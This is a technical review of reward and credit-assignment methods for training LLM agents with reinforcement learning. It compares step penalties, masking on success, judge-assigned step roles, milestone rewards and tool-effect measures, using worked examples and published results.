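One experiment illustrates the need for demonstrations. To change a protected file, the agent had to read an access file and request permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. Every method that relied on rewards alone scored zero because the model never tried reading the access file. After a single demonstration, the model reached full success on new tasks.

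An outcome reward doesn't always prevent the trap. When Li and colleagues added penalties for violations to the task reward, their networks' task scores fell from 100% to 10.7% in one case and from 98.3% to 16.0% in the other. The share of episodes that were complete and free of violations rose only from 6.7% to 8.0% and from 8.7% to 12.7%. They suggest that frequent waiting may explain this. Their reward gave no credit for compliance, which fits the third design rule. However, these were small networks trained from scratch, and a language model may behave differently.

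In simulated airline customer service, Li and Shi applied general rules to a language model, such as confirming before making a call to the booking system, and the model soon stopped making the risky calls at all. Rules based on the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem but still didn't outperform the outcome reward alone on average. In one comparison, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone, and from 0.10 to 0.35 with policy rules added. The policy rules specified which changes were allowed, but not which one the customer wanted.

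### How much the penalties reduced violations

The most direct tests on successful episodes use simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Li and Shi set rules such as checking a precondition before acting, not repeating a request that someone has just refused, and reading a file before changing it. Models that learned from the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the rule engine, nearly all episodes were free of violations and the success rate stayed high. This held for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the models took about as many actions as before.

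This is good evidence that an agent can succeed often and still learn to obey, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the full method also uses credits and demonstrations and gradually removes the path scores once the model complies. Without the credits and demonstrations, penalties didn't reliably produce behaviour that was both successful and compliant.

Li and Shi didn't test masking on success either. Their outcome-only version is a rough substitute, because when nearly every episode succeeds, the masked return is almost the same as the outcome reward, so masking would presumably have left many of the violations in place. The substitute is least accurate early in training, when more episodes fail and masking would still penalize violations in them. A model might learn some of the rules then and keep following them later.

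The other main test uses TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which the agent types real shell commands. The rule engine penalised destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories or dropping a database. These are averages over five seeds with a 4-billion-parameter model:

| | Outcome reward only | With path penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
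| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than four-fifths, and the model did more useful work, so it wasn't avoiding penalties by doing nothing. The difference in success is well within the variation between seeds. But about nine in ten of these episodes failed, and masking on success would have kept the penalties in all of those, so a masked version might have reduced violations almost as much. Li and Shi say they still need to test the method on a more capable model.

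### What an error costs later in the episode

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to discourage ordinary errors too, such as the mistyped command at step 3. The command and its error message stay in the context for every later step, so even a repaired error might make the rest of the task harder.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 40.1% of episodes whose text contained no failed actions or error messages. It succeeded in 6.7% of episodes where these made up at least 40% of the text. This comparison alone proves little, because harder tasks cause both more errors and more failures.

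So Wang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They stopped episodes a quarter or half of the way through, then let the model continue from the same situation with the same number of actions left. In some continuations they first inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, none of which changed anything in the simulated house. In others they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table gives the change in the success rate, in percentage points, compared with an unaltered history:

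| Turns inserted | Failed, at a quarter | Neutral, at a quarter | Failed, at half | Neutral, at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Error text lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. With three turns, about two-thirds of the drop came from the extra length alone.

Deleting the model's own most recent failed turn raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. At least in ALFWorld, this counts against the argument that an error message may be the best documentation an agent gets, though a shell or a programming interface may return more useful messages. The result also suggests another remedy that needs no penalties, which is to have a program remove failed turns from the context while the agent works.

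Wang and colleagues chose to train models to make fewer errors. Their method, Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS), gives each episode a validity score, which is the share of its tool calls that ran without an error. It normalises this score within the group, normalises success separately, and mixes the two advantages:

A = (1 − λ)·A(success) + λ·A(validity)

The weight on validity, λ, was 0.5 in four of the six settings tested and 0.17 in the other two. If every attempt in a group succeeds, the success term is zero, but the validity term still ranks the attempts by how cleanly their tools ran.

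If all ten steps of the example count as tool calls, its validity score is 0.9, because only the call with the typo failed. In a group with three clean successes, its validity advantage is −1.73, and with λ at 0.5 its final advantage is −0.87. Every step in the episode, including the repair, gets that final advantage, which is the side effect that supporters of masking warn about. The deletion doesn't lower the score, because the command ran without an error.

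Wang and colleagues compared TFAS with the outcome reward alone and with a version that added the validity score to the reward before normalising. They tested a 4-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model in each of three environments, including ReTool, which involves mathematics with Python, and OpenThinkImg, which involves questions about charts.

| Setting | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, validity in reward | Accuracy, TFAS | Error text, outcome only | Error text, TFAS |
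|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4B | 50.4% | 52.5% | 54.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| ReTool, 8B | 55.1% | 56.2% | 58.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| OpenThinkImg, 4B | 44.3% | 46.5% | 49.3% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| OpenThinkImg, 8B | 49.2% | 49.5% | 52.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 17.8% | 20.9% | 24.3% | 23.7% | 10.1% |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 41.2% | 8.7% | 2.8% |

TFAS had the highest accuracy in every setting. Three full repeats on ALFWorld gave almost the same results. With the larger model, they averaged 31.2% for the outcome reward and 41.4% for TFAS, so that gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

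The models also did not become worse at recovering from errors. Among episodes with at least one error, the success rate was higher under TFAS than under the outcome reward in five of the six settings. For the larger model on ALFWorld, it was 52.4% under TFAS and 21.0% under the outcome reward. Some of this gain may come from selection, because the errors that remain after training could be the easiest to repair. But if penalizing whole episodes for their errors had taught the models to give up, the success rate should have fallen.

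TFAS ranks failures as well as successes, and no version left successes out of the ranking, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from comparing one success with another. *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also includes execution failures in the advantage, but does so step by step, which should avoid penalizing the repair for the error.

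### Judging the path only in successful episodes

*TreeFlex*, which penalises steps only in successful episodes, takes its formula from Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, who train agents to move parts of a long task into separate branches. The advantage of a token is

Aₜ = (clip(R + Qₜ, 0, 1) − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

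where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Qₜ is the penalty on that token. The clip function raises any value below 0 to 0 and lowers any value above 1 to 1. A failed tool call has a penalty of −1. In a failed episode, R + Q is −1, which the clip raises to 0, the same as for any other step. In a successful episode, R + Q is 0, so the failed call counts as if it belonged to a failure.

In a group with two successes and two failures, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If the ten-step example is one of the successes, its typo gets −1 and its other nine steps get +1. The repair keeps its full credit because the penalty doesn't enter the group mean or spread to other steps. The deletion also gets +1 because its call didn't fail.

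When every attempt succeeds, the standard deviation is zero, and *TreeFlex* divides by 1 instead. The failed call still gets −1, while steps without a penalty get zero.

The method of Sun and colleagues raised accuracy over ordinary GRPO from 56.7% to 62.0% on 150 research questions and from 56.4% to 58.0% on 500 coding tasks, or eight more tasks solved on each set. The share of coding episodes that finished within the context limit rose much more, from 61.2% to 96.2%. But Sun and colleagues tested the penalty for failed calls together with two others, for crowding the main context and for straying from a branch's assignment, and those two are more likely to explain why more episodes finished.

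Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, grade successes by quality instead of subtracting penalties. Their agents zoom in on parts of a large image to answer a question, and the reward is

reward = correctness × process score

Correctness is 0 or 1, so a wrong answer earns nothing however careful the search was. A correct answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on a process score for how the agent found it. Chen and colleagues recorded how people searched the images for 1,104 questions. A second model compares the agent's search with the person's and scores it on five points, such as whether the agent found enough evidence for its answer.

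Keeping penalties after a success is meant to stop training from rewarding lucky guesses. Suppose four correct attempts have process scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 and the last −1.73, so the model learns to avoid a search that led to the right answer. If two attempts had been wrong and the correct ones had scored 0.9 and 0.5, the weaker success would get +0.40. GRPO therefore discourages a weak success when the rest of the group did better and encourages it when other attempts failed.

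Chen and colleagues trained four models and tested them on six sets of questions. Training with process scores gave average accuracy 2.5 to 10.3 points higher than training with the outcome reward alone, and the largest gain was from 34.0% to 44.3%. In a separate test, they trained one version of a model with process scores and another with the outcome reward, each on 400 questions, then trained both on 600 questions with the outcome reward. In this second stage, the version that had started with process scores gained 6.13 points and the other gained 0.91. Learning to search properly first seems to have made the later outcome reward more useful.

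They also report that outcome-only training makes searches worse. On the hardest test set, this training raised one model's accuracy from 6.60% to 8.49%, while the process score of its correct answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6. Those percentages correspond to 7 and 9 correct answers out of 106, too few to show that the process score declined. Averaged over all six test sets, the process score hardly changed.

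Much of the gain depends on the human records. When the judge scored searches without them, average accuracy was 36.4%, only 2.4 points higher than with the outcome reward alone. When Chen and colleagues matched each search with the record for a different question, accuracy fell to 28.6%, lower than before reinforcement learning. Grading successful episodes can therefore lower accuracy if the grades are wrong.

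DRIM, which judged the search only when the answer was wrong, also outperformed using the outcome reward alone on the same hard test set. Neither team tested a version that judged every search whether or not the answer was correct.

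## The case for judging each step by what it did

A third group of researchers thinks a step's penalty shouldn't depend on the episode's outcome. Masking on success cancels penalties in successful episodes, while *TreeFlex* applies them only in those episodes. Either rule will treat some steps wrongly, because good and bad steps occur in both successful and failed episodes.

*TRIAGE* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view, with examples from agents trained by ordinary GRPO. In ALFWorld, an agent that had to put a cool apple in the bin examined the fridge 15 times in a row, found an apple elsewhere and finished after 34 steps, all of which GRPO encouraged. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent looking for a desk chose a Christmas kitchen mat, searched twice more with new wording, but bought the mat anyway. GRPO discouraged all 11 steps, even though the two new searches were a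 sensible response to the wrong choice.

Li and Shi's rule engine judges individual actions regardless of the outcome, but it is hard to write a fixed rule for whether a search was worth making. *TRIAGE* uses a language model to make that judgment.

### Four roles for a step

The judge is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each step it receives the task, the action and its result, and up to five steps on either side. It doesn't receive the final outcome, which GRPO already uses. It then assigns one of four roles:

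- *Decisive progress* completes something that the task requires. In the ten-step example, this would cover the fix at step 8.
- *Exploration* gathers new information. Opening the test file at step 2 counts, and the empty search at step 5 probably does too, as a reasonable first look.
- *No progress* changes nothing and reveals nothing, but does no harm. The typo at step 3 probably belongs here.
- *Regression* either damages something or repeats an action that has nothing more to reveal. The deletion at step 7 belongs here, provided that the judge recognises it as damage.

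Each role has a fixed value c, which is 1 for decisive progress, 0.5 for exploration, −0.1 for no progress and −0.5 for regression. The training program scales this value by a weight λ and adds it to the advantage from GRPO, which here depends only on success:

A(step) = A(GRPO) + λ·c(role)

The weight is 0.2 for ALFWorld and WebShop, and 0.4 for Search-QA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching. With a weight of 0.2, the advantages come out as follows:

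| Role | Success, half the group failed | Success, whole group succeeded | Failure, half the group succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | +1.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Exploration | +1.10 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| No progress | +0.98 | −0.02 | −1.02 |
| Regression | +0.90 | −0.10 | −1.10 |

The program then normalises these numbers across the whole batch, which rescales and shifts them but keeps their order.

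The corrections are small. If half the group failed, the deletion still gets +0.90, so training reinforces it almost as much as the fix. The penalty makes the deletion less likely mainly when every attempt succeeds and GRPO contributes nothing. Masking on success would remove the penalty in those groups.

### Why a label might improve the credit

*TRIAGE* supports the method with a mathematical argument. Suppose each step has a true advantage, which nobody can observe. The residual, δ, is the true advantage minus the one that GRPO assigns. Among all corrections that depend only on a step's role, the average residual for that role (a projection, in mathematical terms) has the smallest average squared error.

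For example, suppose a pointless repeat has a true advantage of −0.2, and GRPO gives it +1 in a success and −1 in a failure. The residuals are −1.2 and +0.8. If three-quarters of the repeats occur in successes, the average residual is −0.7. Adding −0.7 to every repeat cuts the mean squared error from 1.24 to 0.75. The reduction, 0.49, is the square of the average residual, so labels reduce the error whenever some role has a nonzero average residual.

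The method uses fixed values because it can't calculate these averages. They change the mean squared error by

λ²·E[c²] − 2λ·E[c·δ]

where E is the average over steps. The error falls if the values tend to have the same sign as the residuals and the weight isn't too large. In the example, the method would add −0.1 to each repeat, which lowers the error from 1.24 to 1.11. If the judge makes so many mistakes that E[c·δ] is zero or negative, no positive weight helps.

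This argument doesn't show that corrections should ignore the outcome. If both the role and the outcome are known, the best corrections in the example are −1.2 in successes and +0.8 in failures, because GRPO has already penalized the repeats in failures too heavily. This is the reverse of masking on success and closer to the formula of Sun and colleagues, in which a failed tool call loses credit only if the episode succeeds.

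The role values in *TRIAGE* change what the agent learns to do, so it matters whether they are right. *TRIAGE* treats the correction as a baseline, like the group average in GRPO, which would make training less noisy without changing its aim. But a baseline can depend on what happened before an action but not on the action itself, and the role describes the action.

### What the role labels added

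The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives success rates, averaged over ten training runs for ALFWorld and WebShop. The Search-QA figures come from single runs because repeating them would have taken too much compute.

| Training | ALFWorld | Search-QA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6% | 43.3% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, trained for twice as long | 83.7% | – | 73.4% |
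| Role labels, full method | 87.5% | 48.1% | 77.2% |
| Role labels, no regression penalty | 81.4% | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| Role labels, no exploration bonus | 85.8% | 47.5% | 75.5% |
| One progress score per step, no roles | 84.8% | 45.9% | 72.1% |
| Role labels from a weak judge | 76.8% | 45.0% | 65.4% |

The full method beat GRPO on all three tasks, including by 7.9 points on ALFWorld and 7.1 points on WebShop. Results varied between runs by about two to three points, so those two gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Calling the judge nearly doubled the time per training step, but GRPO still scored lower when it trained for twice as many steps. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 45.2% to 56.4% on ALFWorld and from 37.5% to 55.9% on WebShop.

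GiGPO gets such a gain without a judge by comparing actions taken from the same situation. It reached 87.8% on ALFWorld and 74.3% on WebShop. On Search-QA it had nothing to compare, because the same situation almost never recurs.

Another alternative learned to predict success from each situation and credited steps that raised the prediction. It reached 85.2% on ALFWorld but only 70.8% on WebShop. Many of the wasted steps on WebShop are repeat clicks on a selected option. The page looks the same after both clicks, so the prediction can't distinguish the useful click from the useless one. The judge can distinguish them because it also receives the earlier actions.

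Setting the regression penalty to zero removed about three-quarters of the gain on ALFWorld, more than half on WebShop and less than a third on Search-QA. Removing the exploration bonus reduced the gain much less. *TRIAGE* takes this as evidence that most of the benefit comes from penalizing bad steps in successful episodes.

However, the ablation removed the penalty from failed episodes as well. No version removed it only from successful ones, so masking on success was not tested. The ablation also raised the value for regression to zero but left the value for no progress at −0.1, so a repeated or damaging action scored higher than a harmless idle one. This may have made the version without the penalty look worse than it should.

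The size of the penalty also mattered. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 85.9% with a regression value of −0.25, 87.5% with −0.5 and 85.1% with −1. WebShop and Search-QA showed the same pattern. The largest penalty probably did worse than the middle one because it does more damage when the judge applies it to the wrong step.

The agents also completed episodes in fewer steps with the role labels than with GRPO, averaging 21.9 rather than 24.5 on ALFWorld and 6.8 rather than 8.0 on WebShop.

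### How accurate the judge has to be

The weak judge in the last row of the table is the same Qwen3-8B model answering without reasoning first. To compare the two settings, annotators who hadn't helped define the roles labelled 135 steps from 18 episodes. They agreed on 88.1% of the steps, and a senior annotator settled the rest.

The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases the judge flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect score is 100.

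| Steps to identify | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regression in successes | 29.2 | 86.1 |
| Regression in failures | 81.1 | 91.9 |
| Exploration in successes | 56.1 | 78.7 |
| Exploration in failures | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| Decisive progress in successes | 55.6 | 65.1 |

The judge performs similarly with and without reasoning on failed episodes, but without reasoning it misidentifies most regressions in successful ones. A bigger model doesn't solve this. Without reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 5.7 on regressions in successful episodes and a 32-billion-parameter judge scored 35.9. With reasoning, they scored 72.7 and 88.6.

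Training with the weak judge did worse than plain GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, and the smaller model showed the same drop. Since the two settings differ mainly in how they label successful episodes, this is better evidence about those episodes than the ablation is. Accurate penalties in successful episodes seem to help, as people who want to keep penalties expect, but inaccurate step judgments can do worse than none, which is why supporters of masking say they trust the final check. Whether to mask a penalty then depends on how well someone can identify the bad steps.

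Even so, wrong penalties may not be the only cause of the weak judge's result. A judge that misses a regression may label it exploration and give it a bonus, so some of the damage could come from rewarding bad steps.

A good judge can also make serious mistakes without spoiling the training. With reasoning, the judge found 31 of the 35 regressions in the successful episodes and wrongly flagged six other steps, including the two purchases that completed the WebShop tasks. WebShop agents still improved by seven points, perhaps because a wrongly flagged purchase keeps its share of the credit for success. Asking the judge for brief evidence with each label also helped. Without it, success rates fell to 83.1% on ALFWorld and 73.5% on WebShop, still above GRPO's.

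The audit is a narrow test, though. Twenty of the 35 regressions come from the single episode with the fridge, and all 35 are needless repeats rather than damage like the deletion in the ten-step example. A judge that flags repeated checks of a fridge might miss a deletion that looks like part of the work.

The judge may also know an episode's outcome when it labels the steps. In one failed Search-QA episode, the agent correctly named Wilhelm Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics, but the answer checker rejected the answer and the judge labelled it a regression. The judge may have inferred the outcome from the steps it received, for example from the response to the answer. If so, its high scores in failed episodes depend partly on the final check.

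### Withholding praise instead of adding a penalty

Gao and colleagues agree that outcome rewards discourage good steps in failed episodes and reinforce bad steps in successful ones, but they use no judge and no penalties. They drop invalid tool calls, repetitive text and poor memory clean-ups from the loss in successful episodes. A poor clean-up might be a summary that leaves out important material or covers too few steps to save much space.

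They also narrow the blame when the agent runs out of context without ever cleaning up its memory. Only the steps taken when space was nearly gone get a negative advantage, not the earlier steps, which may have been good.

Dropping a step can be harsher than penalising it. In a group where half the attempts fail, a dropped step gets zero while the rest of the successful episode gets +1. Under the rule in *TRIAGE*, a regression in the same episode would still get +0.90. Dropping a step also gives the others slightly more credit, because the program averages the loss over the remaining tokens. If one of ten equally long steps is dropped, each of the other nine counts for a ninth of the episode instead of a tenth.

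When the whole group succeeds, every step gets zero and dropping a step changes nothing. Gao and colleagues filtered out in advance the tasks that their model always solved, so this case matters less for them.

In the ablation, the complete method did better than ordinary GRPO at both model sizes. But it also changed how episodes of different lengths are weighted in the loss, so the benefit of dropping bad steps alone is unknown. No version penalised those steps, so it is also unknown whether withholding credit from them is enough.

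### Rewarding milestones

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, identify the important good steps instead of judging the bad ones. Their agents operate Android phones. When an agent first succeeds at a task, a language model turns the episode into a short list of milestones, such as opening the search page or entering a name, and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. A smaller model compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if their similarity is above 0.75.

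The reward for each step is

R(step) = success + 0.5 × format + λ × milestone reward

The success term is 1 or 0, and the format term is −1 if the phone can't interpret the action. The weight λ starts at 0.3 and shrinks during training. In a successful episode, a step that reaches a milestone gets its similarity score as the milestone reward, and other steps get nothing extra. In a failed episode, every step gets a reward equal to the share of milestones the agent reached, and a step that reaches a milestone also gets half its similarity score.

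The format penalty applies whatever the outcome, so the method doesn't mask it. The milestone reward depends on the outcome, but it only determines where extra credit goes.

Giving some steps extra credit can still penalise the others. Suppose the rule were applied to the bug-fixing task, with three milestones: finding the faulty line, rewriting it and submitting the change. If every attempt succeeds in ten steps and each milestone matches with a similarity of 0.9, the three milestone steps each receive 1.27 and the other seven each receive 1. Zheng and colleagues normalise over all the steps in the group, which gives each milestone step +1.53 and each of the others −0.65. The typo, its repair and the deletion all get −0.65, and so does opening the test file, which may have been necessary.

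On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the method did better than both alternatives:

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Outcome reward | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Language model's score for each step | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Milestone reward | 31.0% | 44.0% |

For each model, the advantage over the outcome reward is five tasks. The step scores are another reason to be cautious about doubtful judgments. GPT-4o produced them, with instructions to answer "no" whenever it was unsure that a step had helped, and the larger model did worse with them than with the outcome reward. However, no one measured how often GPT-4o was wrong.

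Milestone matching isn't very accurate either. It gave the right answer for 81.3% of 500 hand-labelled pairs, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o. But it was about 70 times as fast as GPT-4o, which matters when a single round of training can need hundreds of judgments. Requiring the agent to reach milestones in order should prevent some of the errors.

In the ablations, results got worse when every step in a successful episode also received the progress share, and worst when failed episodes lost that share. Zheng and colleagues conclude that successes need credit only at the critical steps, while failures need a broader reward for partial progress. They didn't remove the milestone reward from successes alone, so it remains unclear how much singling out good steps in successes helps.

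### Measuring what a tool call changed

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a step's effect instead of asking a model to judge it. Its agents answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of the picture. The training program interrupts the agent just before the tool call and makes it answer from the information it has so far. It asks for another answer after the agent has seen the tool's result and reasoned about it. The ordinary answer checker scores each answer as 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing or unreadable.

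The value of the call is the second score minus the first:

Δ = r(after) − r(before)

Δ is 2 when a call turns a wrong answer into a right one, −2 when it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 when it makes no difference. Because the second answer also draws on the reasoning after the call, Δ measures the effect of the call and that reasoning together.

The program uses Δ to decide which parts of the attempt receive the advantage from the final answer:

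| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Reasoning before the call | Call and later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Praise | Praise |
| Right | Right | Praise | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither | Blame |
| Wrong | Wrong | Blame | Neither |

A redundant call in a successful episode therefore loses its positive credit, much like an invalid tool call under the rule of Gao and colleagues. A call that fails to produce a correct answer to a hard question is not penalized, so the agent will keep trying the tool on such questions. This protects exploration in failed episodes, where masking on success would leave the penalties in place.

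Feng and colleagues prove that this routing can withhold positive credit but never make it negative. Their full method can make it negative, because it also compares Δ within the group and adds the result with a weight of 0.15. Suppose all four attempts at a question succeed, but only two of them needed the tool. If their Δ values are 2, 2, 0 and 0, the two that needed the tool get an advantage of +0.15 and the two that didn't get −0.15. The second pair is slightly penalized throughout, even for reasoning that had already found the answer.

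The difference between the two scores, Δ, is meant to stop the model from inflating the measurement by writing down its answer early. An early answer raises both scores equally, so Δ stays the same. In principle, the model could still raise Δ by reasoning badly before the call and correcting itself afterwards, although the reward for the final answer gives it no incentive to stay wrong.

On five sets of image questions, the full method averaged 72.0%. Without the routing, the average fell to 70.0%. It fell to 67.5% when the program rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of their difference, which rewards the model for answering early. The second comparison shows the harm of a badly designed step reward more than the benefit of a good one. The first supports the routing as a whole, but it removes all four rules in the table at once, and only one of them withholds credit in successful episodes.

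Measuring a call by its effect on the answer avoids a judge's mistakes, but it can't detect harm that leaves the answer unchanged. If the same measurement worked for the bug-fixing agent, the deletion at step 7 would have a value of zero, because the tests pass with or without the file. The program would treat the deletion as a redundant call and give it no credit, but the deletion itself would add no penalty.

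## Does a penalty in a successful episode misassign credit?

Standard theory doesn't support the main argument for masking on success, which is that a penalty in a successful episode wrongly counts against a step that did no harm, or even helped. The return from a step includes its own penalty and all later rewards and penalties, so a step that makes success more likely gets credit for that too.

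Suppose an agent can search the code before editing it. The search incurs a penalty of 0.1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, and success earns a reward of 1. The expected return is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 with the search and 0.4 without it, so searching raises the expected return by 0.2. If the agent currently searches in half of its attempts, its expected return before it decides is 0.5. Searching then has an advantage of +0.1 and not searching has an advantage of −0.1, so training reinforces the search despite its penalty.

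With a penalty of 0.1, a search is worth making if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.1. Masking lowers this threshold because the penalty then applies only to failed attempts. The expected return with the search becomes 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.67, a net gain of 0.27. The agent should search with or without masking here, but masking can change the decision in closer cases. If the chance of success without the search is 0.4, the search has to raise it above 0.5 to be worthwhile under the ordinary return, but only above about 0.455 under masking. Masking therefore still reinforces a search that raises the chance to 0.47, even though the gain of 0.07 is smaller than the 0.1 penalty.

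Whether that is a mistake depends on what the 0.1 stands for. If searches cost money or take time, masking teaches the agent to search too much. If the designers added the penalty only to speed up learning, they may not mind the extra searches.

Supporters of masking must therefore also claim that real training programs fail to credit a step with the success that follows. This can happen when the program scales or applies the penalty separately from success, when it gives every step the same advantage, when the penalty is on the wrong step, or when there are too few attempts for the later benefit to show.

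### Penalties scaled separately from success

Li and Shi, and Wang and colleagues, normalise step scores and success separately. *GDPO* (2026), a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward in any set separately, gives a good reason for doing so. Suppose two attempts can each earn two rewards, and one earns neither. GRPO gives the other attempt the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both, because GRPO divides by the spread within the group.

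But separate normalisation discards the size of the penalty, which is a problem when the penalty is meant to be small. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains language models to be both accurate and fast, describes this as a benefit because every reward has equal standing "regardless of its raw magnitude".

Take 20 attempts at the task above. Ten include the search and seven of those succeed, while four of the ten without it succeed. The table gives the average advantage of each kind of attempt under four ways of scoring, with equal weight on success and the penalty when they are separate:

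| Scoring | With the search | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards, then normalise | +0.21 | −0.21 |
| Add the rewards, then normalise, with masking | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Normalise separately, then add | −0.70 | +0.70 |
| Normalise separately, then add, with masking | −0.12 | +0.12 |

Separate normalisation makes training discourage a search whose benefit outweighs its penalty. A penalty of 0.001 would have the same effect as one of 0.1, because dividing by the spread turns either penalty into −1 for every attempt with the search and +1 for every attempt without it.

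Masking reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. It also increases the normalised penalty on the three failed attempts that included the search from −1 to −2.38, because only those three are still penalised and normalising makes a rarer penalty larger.

A smaller penalty weight works better. In this example, the search keeps a positive advantage if the penalty weight is less than about 0.3 times the success weight. If the search were a failed tool call, the weight of 0.5 that Wang and colleagues mostly used would be too large. Their method still improved accuracy, which suggests that failed calls in their tasks rarely helped as much as this search does.

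A program can also normalise success within the group and then subtract the penalty directly from the advantage of the penalised step. Suppose every attempt needs the search, makes it and succeeds. The advantage from success is then zero for all of them, so the search gets only its penalty. Masking fixes this, but it also removes the penalty for avoidable errors in the same group. Without masking, the misassignment partly corrects itself. As the search becomes less likely, some attempts will skip it and fail, and those that search and succeed will then get a positive advantage.

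### One advantage for every step

Ordinary GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so in the ten-step example the penalty for the typo also counts against the repair. Cancelling the penalties before comparing attempts prevents this in successful episodes, but leaves nothing to learn from a group in which every attempt succeeds. A narrower fix is to credit each step only with the rewards from that step on, so that the penalty still counts against the typo but no longer against the later repair.

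Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, show how adding other rewards to correctness can give a correct answer a negative advantage. Their model writes whole proofs in Lean, so there are no agent steps, but the same arithmetic applies to episodes. The reward for a proof is

s = α·l + a

where l is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, α is the weight on correctness, and a is a weighted average of other scores between 0 and 1, for example for brevity. Let p be the share of the group that is correct and ā the group's average of a. The group's average reward is then αp + ā, so a correct proof falls below it exactly when

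ā − a > α(1 − p)

When α is 1 and half the group's proofs are correct, a correct proof's total reward falls below the group average only if its other scores are more than 0.5 below average. When nine in ten are correct, a shortfall of just over 0.1 is enough, and when all are correct, any shortfall is enough. The problem therefore gets worse as the model improves.

Yan and colleagues use a stricter condition: the correct proofs must have a lower average reward than the whole group, which happens only if the wrong proofs beat them by more than α on the other scores. They present this condition as necessary, but it is only sufficient, because one correct proof can fall below the group average while the others stay above it. They also assume that the group contains both correct and wrong proofs, that every reward has a positive weight, and that the other scores are independent of correctness.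 If the scores are independent, the condition would be met only by chance.

In the experiments, a correct proof scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The length and repetition scores each range from −1 to +1 and have the same weight as correctness. A long, repetitive correct proof can therefore total nearly −1, while a short wrong one can total nearly +1.

In their remedy, the sign of the advantage depends only on correctness. Each proof's combined score on the other rewards is rescaled to a value â, so that the worst in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. A correct proof has an advantage of â, which can be zero but not negative, and a wrong one has an advantage of −(1 − â). Unlike masking, this still ranks successes against each other.

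They tested the remedy on an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over ten runs. MiniF2F contains 244 problems, MathOlympiadBench 360 and PutnamBench 644.

| Reward | MiniF2F | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench | Tokens per attempt, MathOlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 84.8% | 61 solved | 27 solved | 28,693 |
| All rewards, ordinary GRPO | 83.2% | 59 solved | 24 solved | 14,906 |
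| All rewards, sign set by correctness | 85.3% | 62 solved | 31 solved | 15,632 |

Adding the other rewards in the ordinary way roughly halved the length of attempts on MathOlympiadBench, but the model solved slightly fewer problems on all three sets. Setting the sign of the advantage by correctness kept most of the reduction in length without lowering the number of problems solved. However, the differences are small, and the model trained with this sign rule had more hard problems in its training data (30% instead of 20%). The rule also gives wrong proofs negative advantages even when the whole group fails, so the gain may not come from protecting correct proofs from negative advantages.

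Yan and colleagues accept some negative advantages on correct proofs when the model mostly solves a problem, and don't regard them all as mistakes. They switch the remedy off once the share of correct proofs passes a set threshold, because they then want the other scores to improve proof quality.

### Wrong labels and too few attempts

Masking removes every penalty in a successful episode, whether or not the penalized step did something wrong. With the *TRIAGE* judge's labels, it would cancel six wrong penalties and 31 correct ones, which isn't worthwhile unless the judge is much less accurate than this one. It would also leave every wrong label in failed episodes uncorrected.

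A passing test doesn't prove that a penalty was wrong, either. To find out what a step contributed, researchers can restore the situation just before it, try a different action and compare the returns. Zhang proves that the text of past episodes may not be enough to tell whether a step helped or harmed. Suppose a hidden condition decides whether an agent searches, and every recorded attempt succeeds. Those records are consistent with searching either raising or lowering the expected reward by 0.5.

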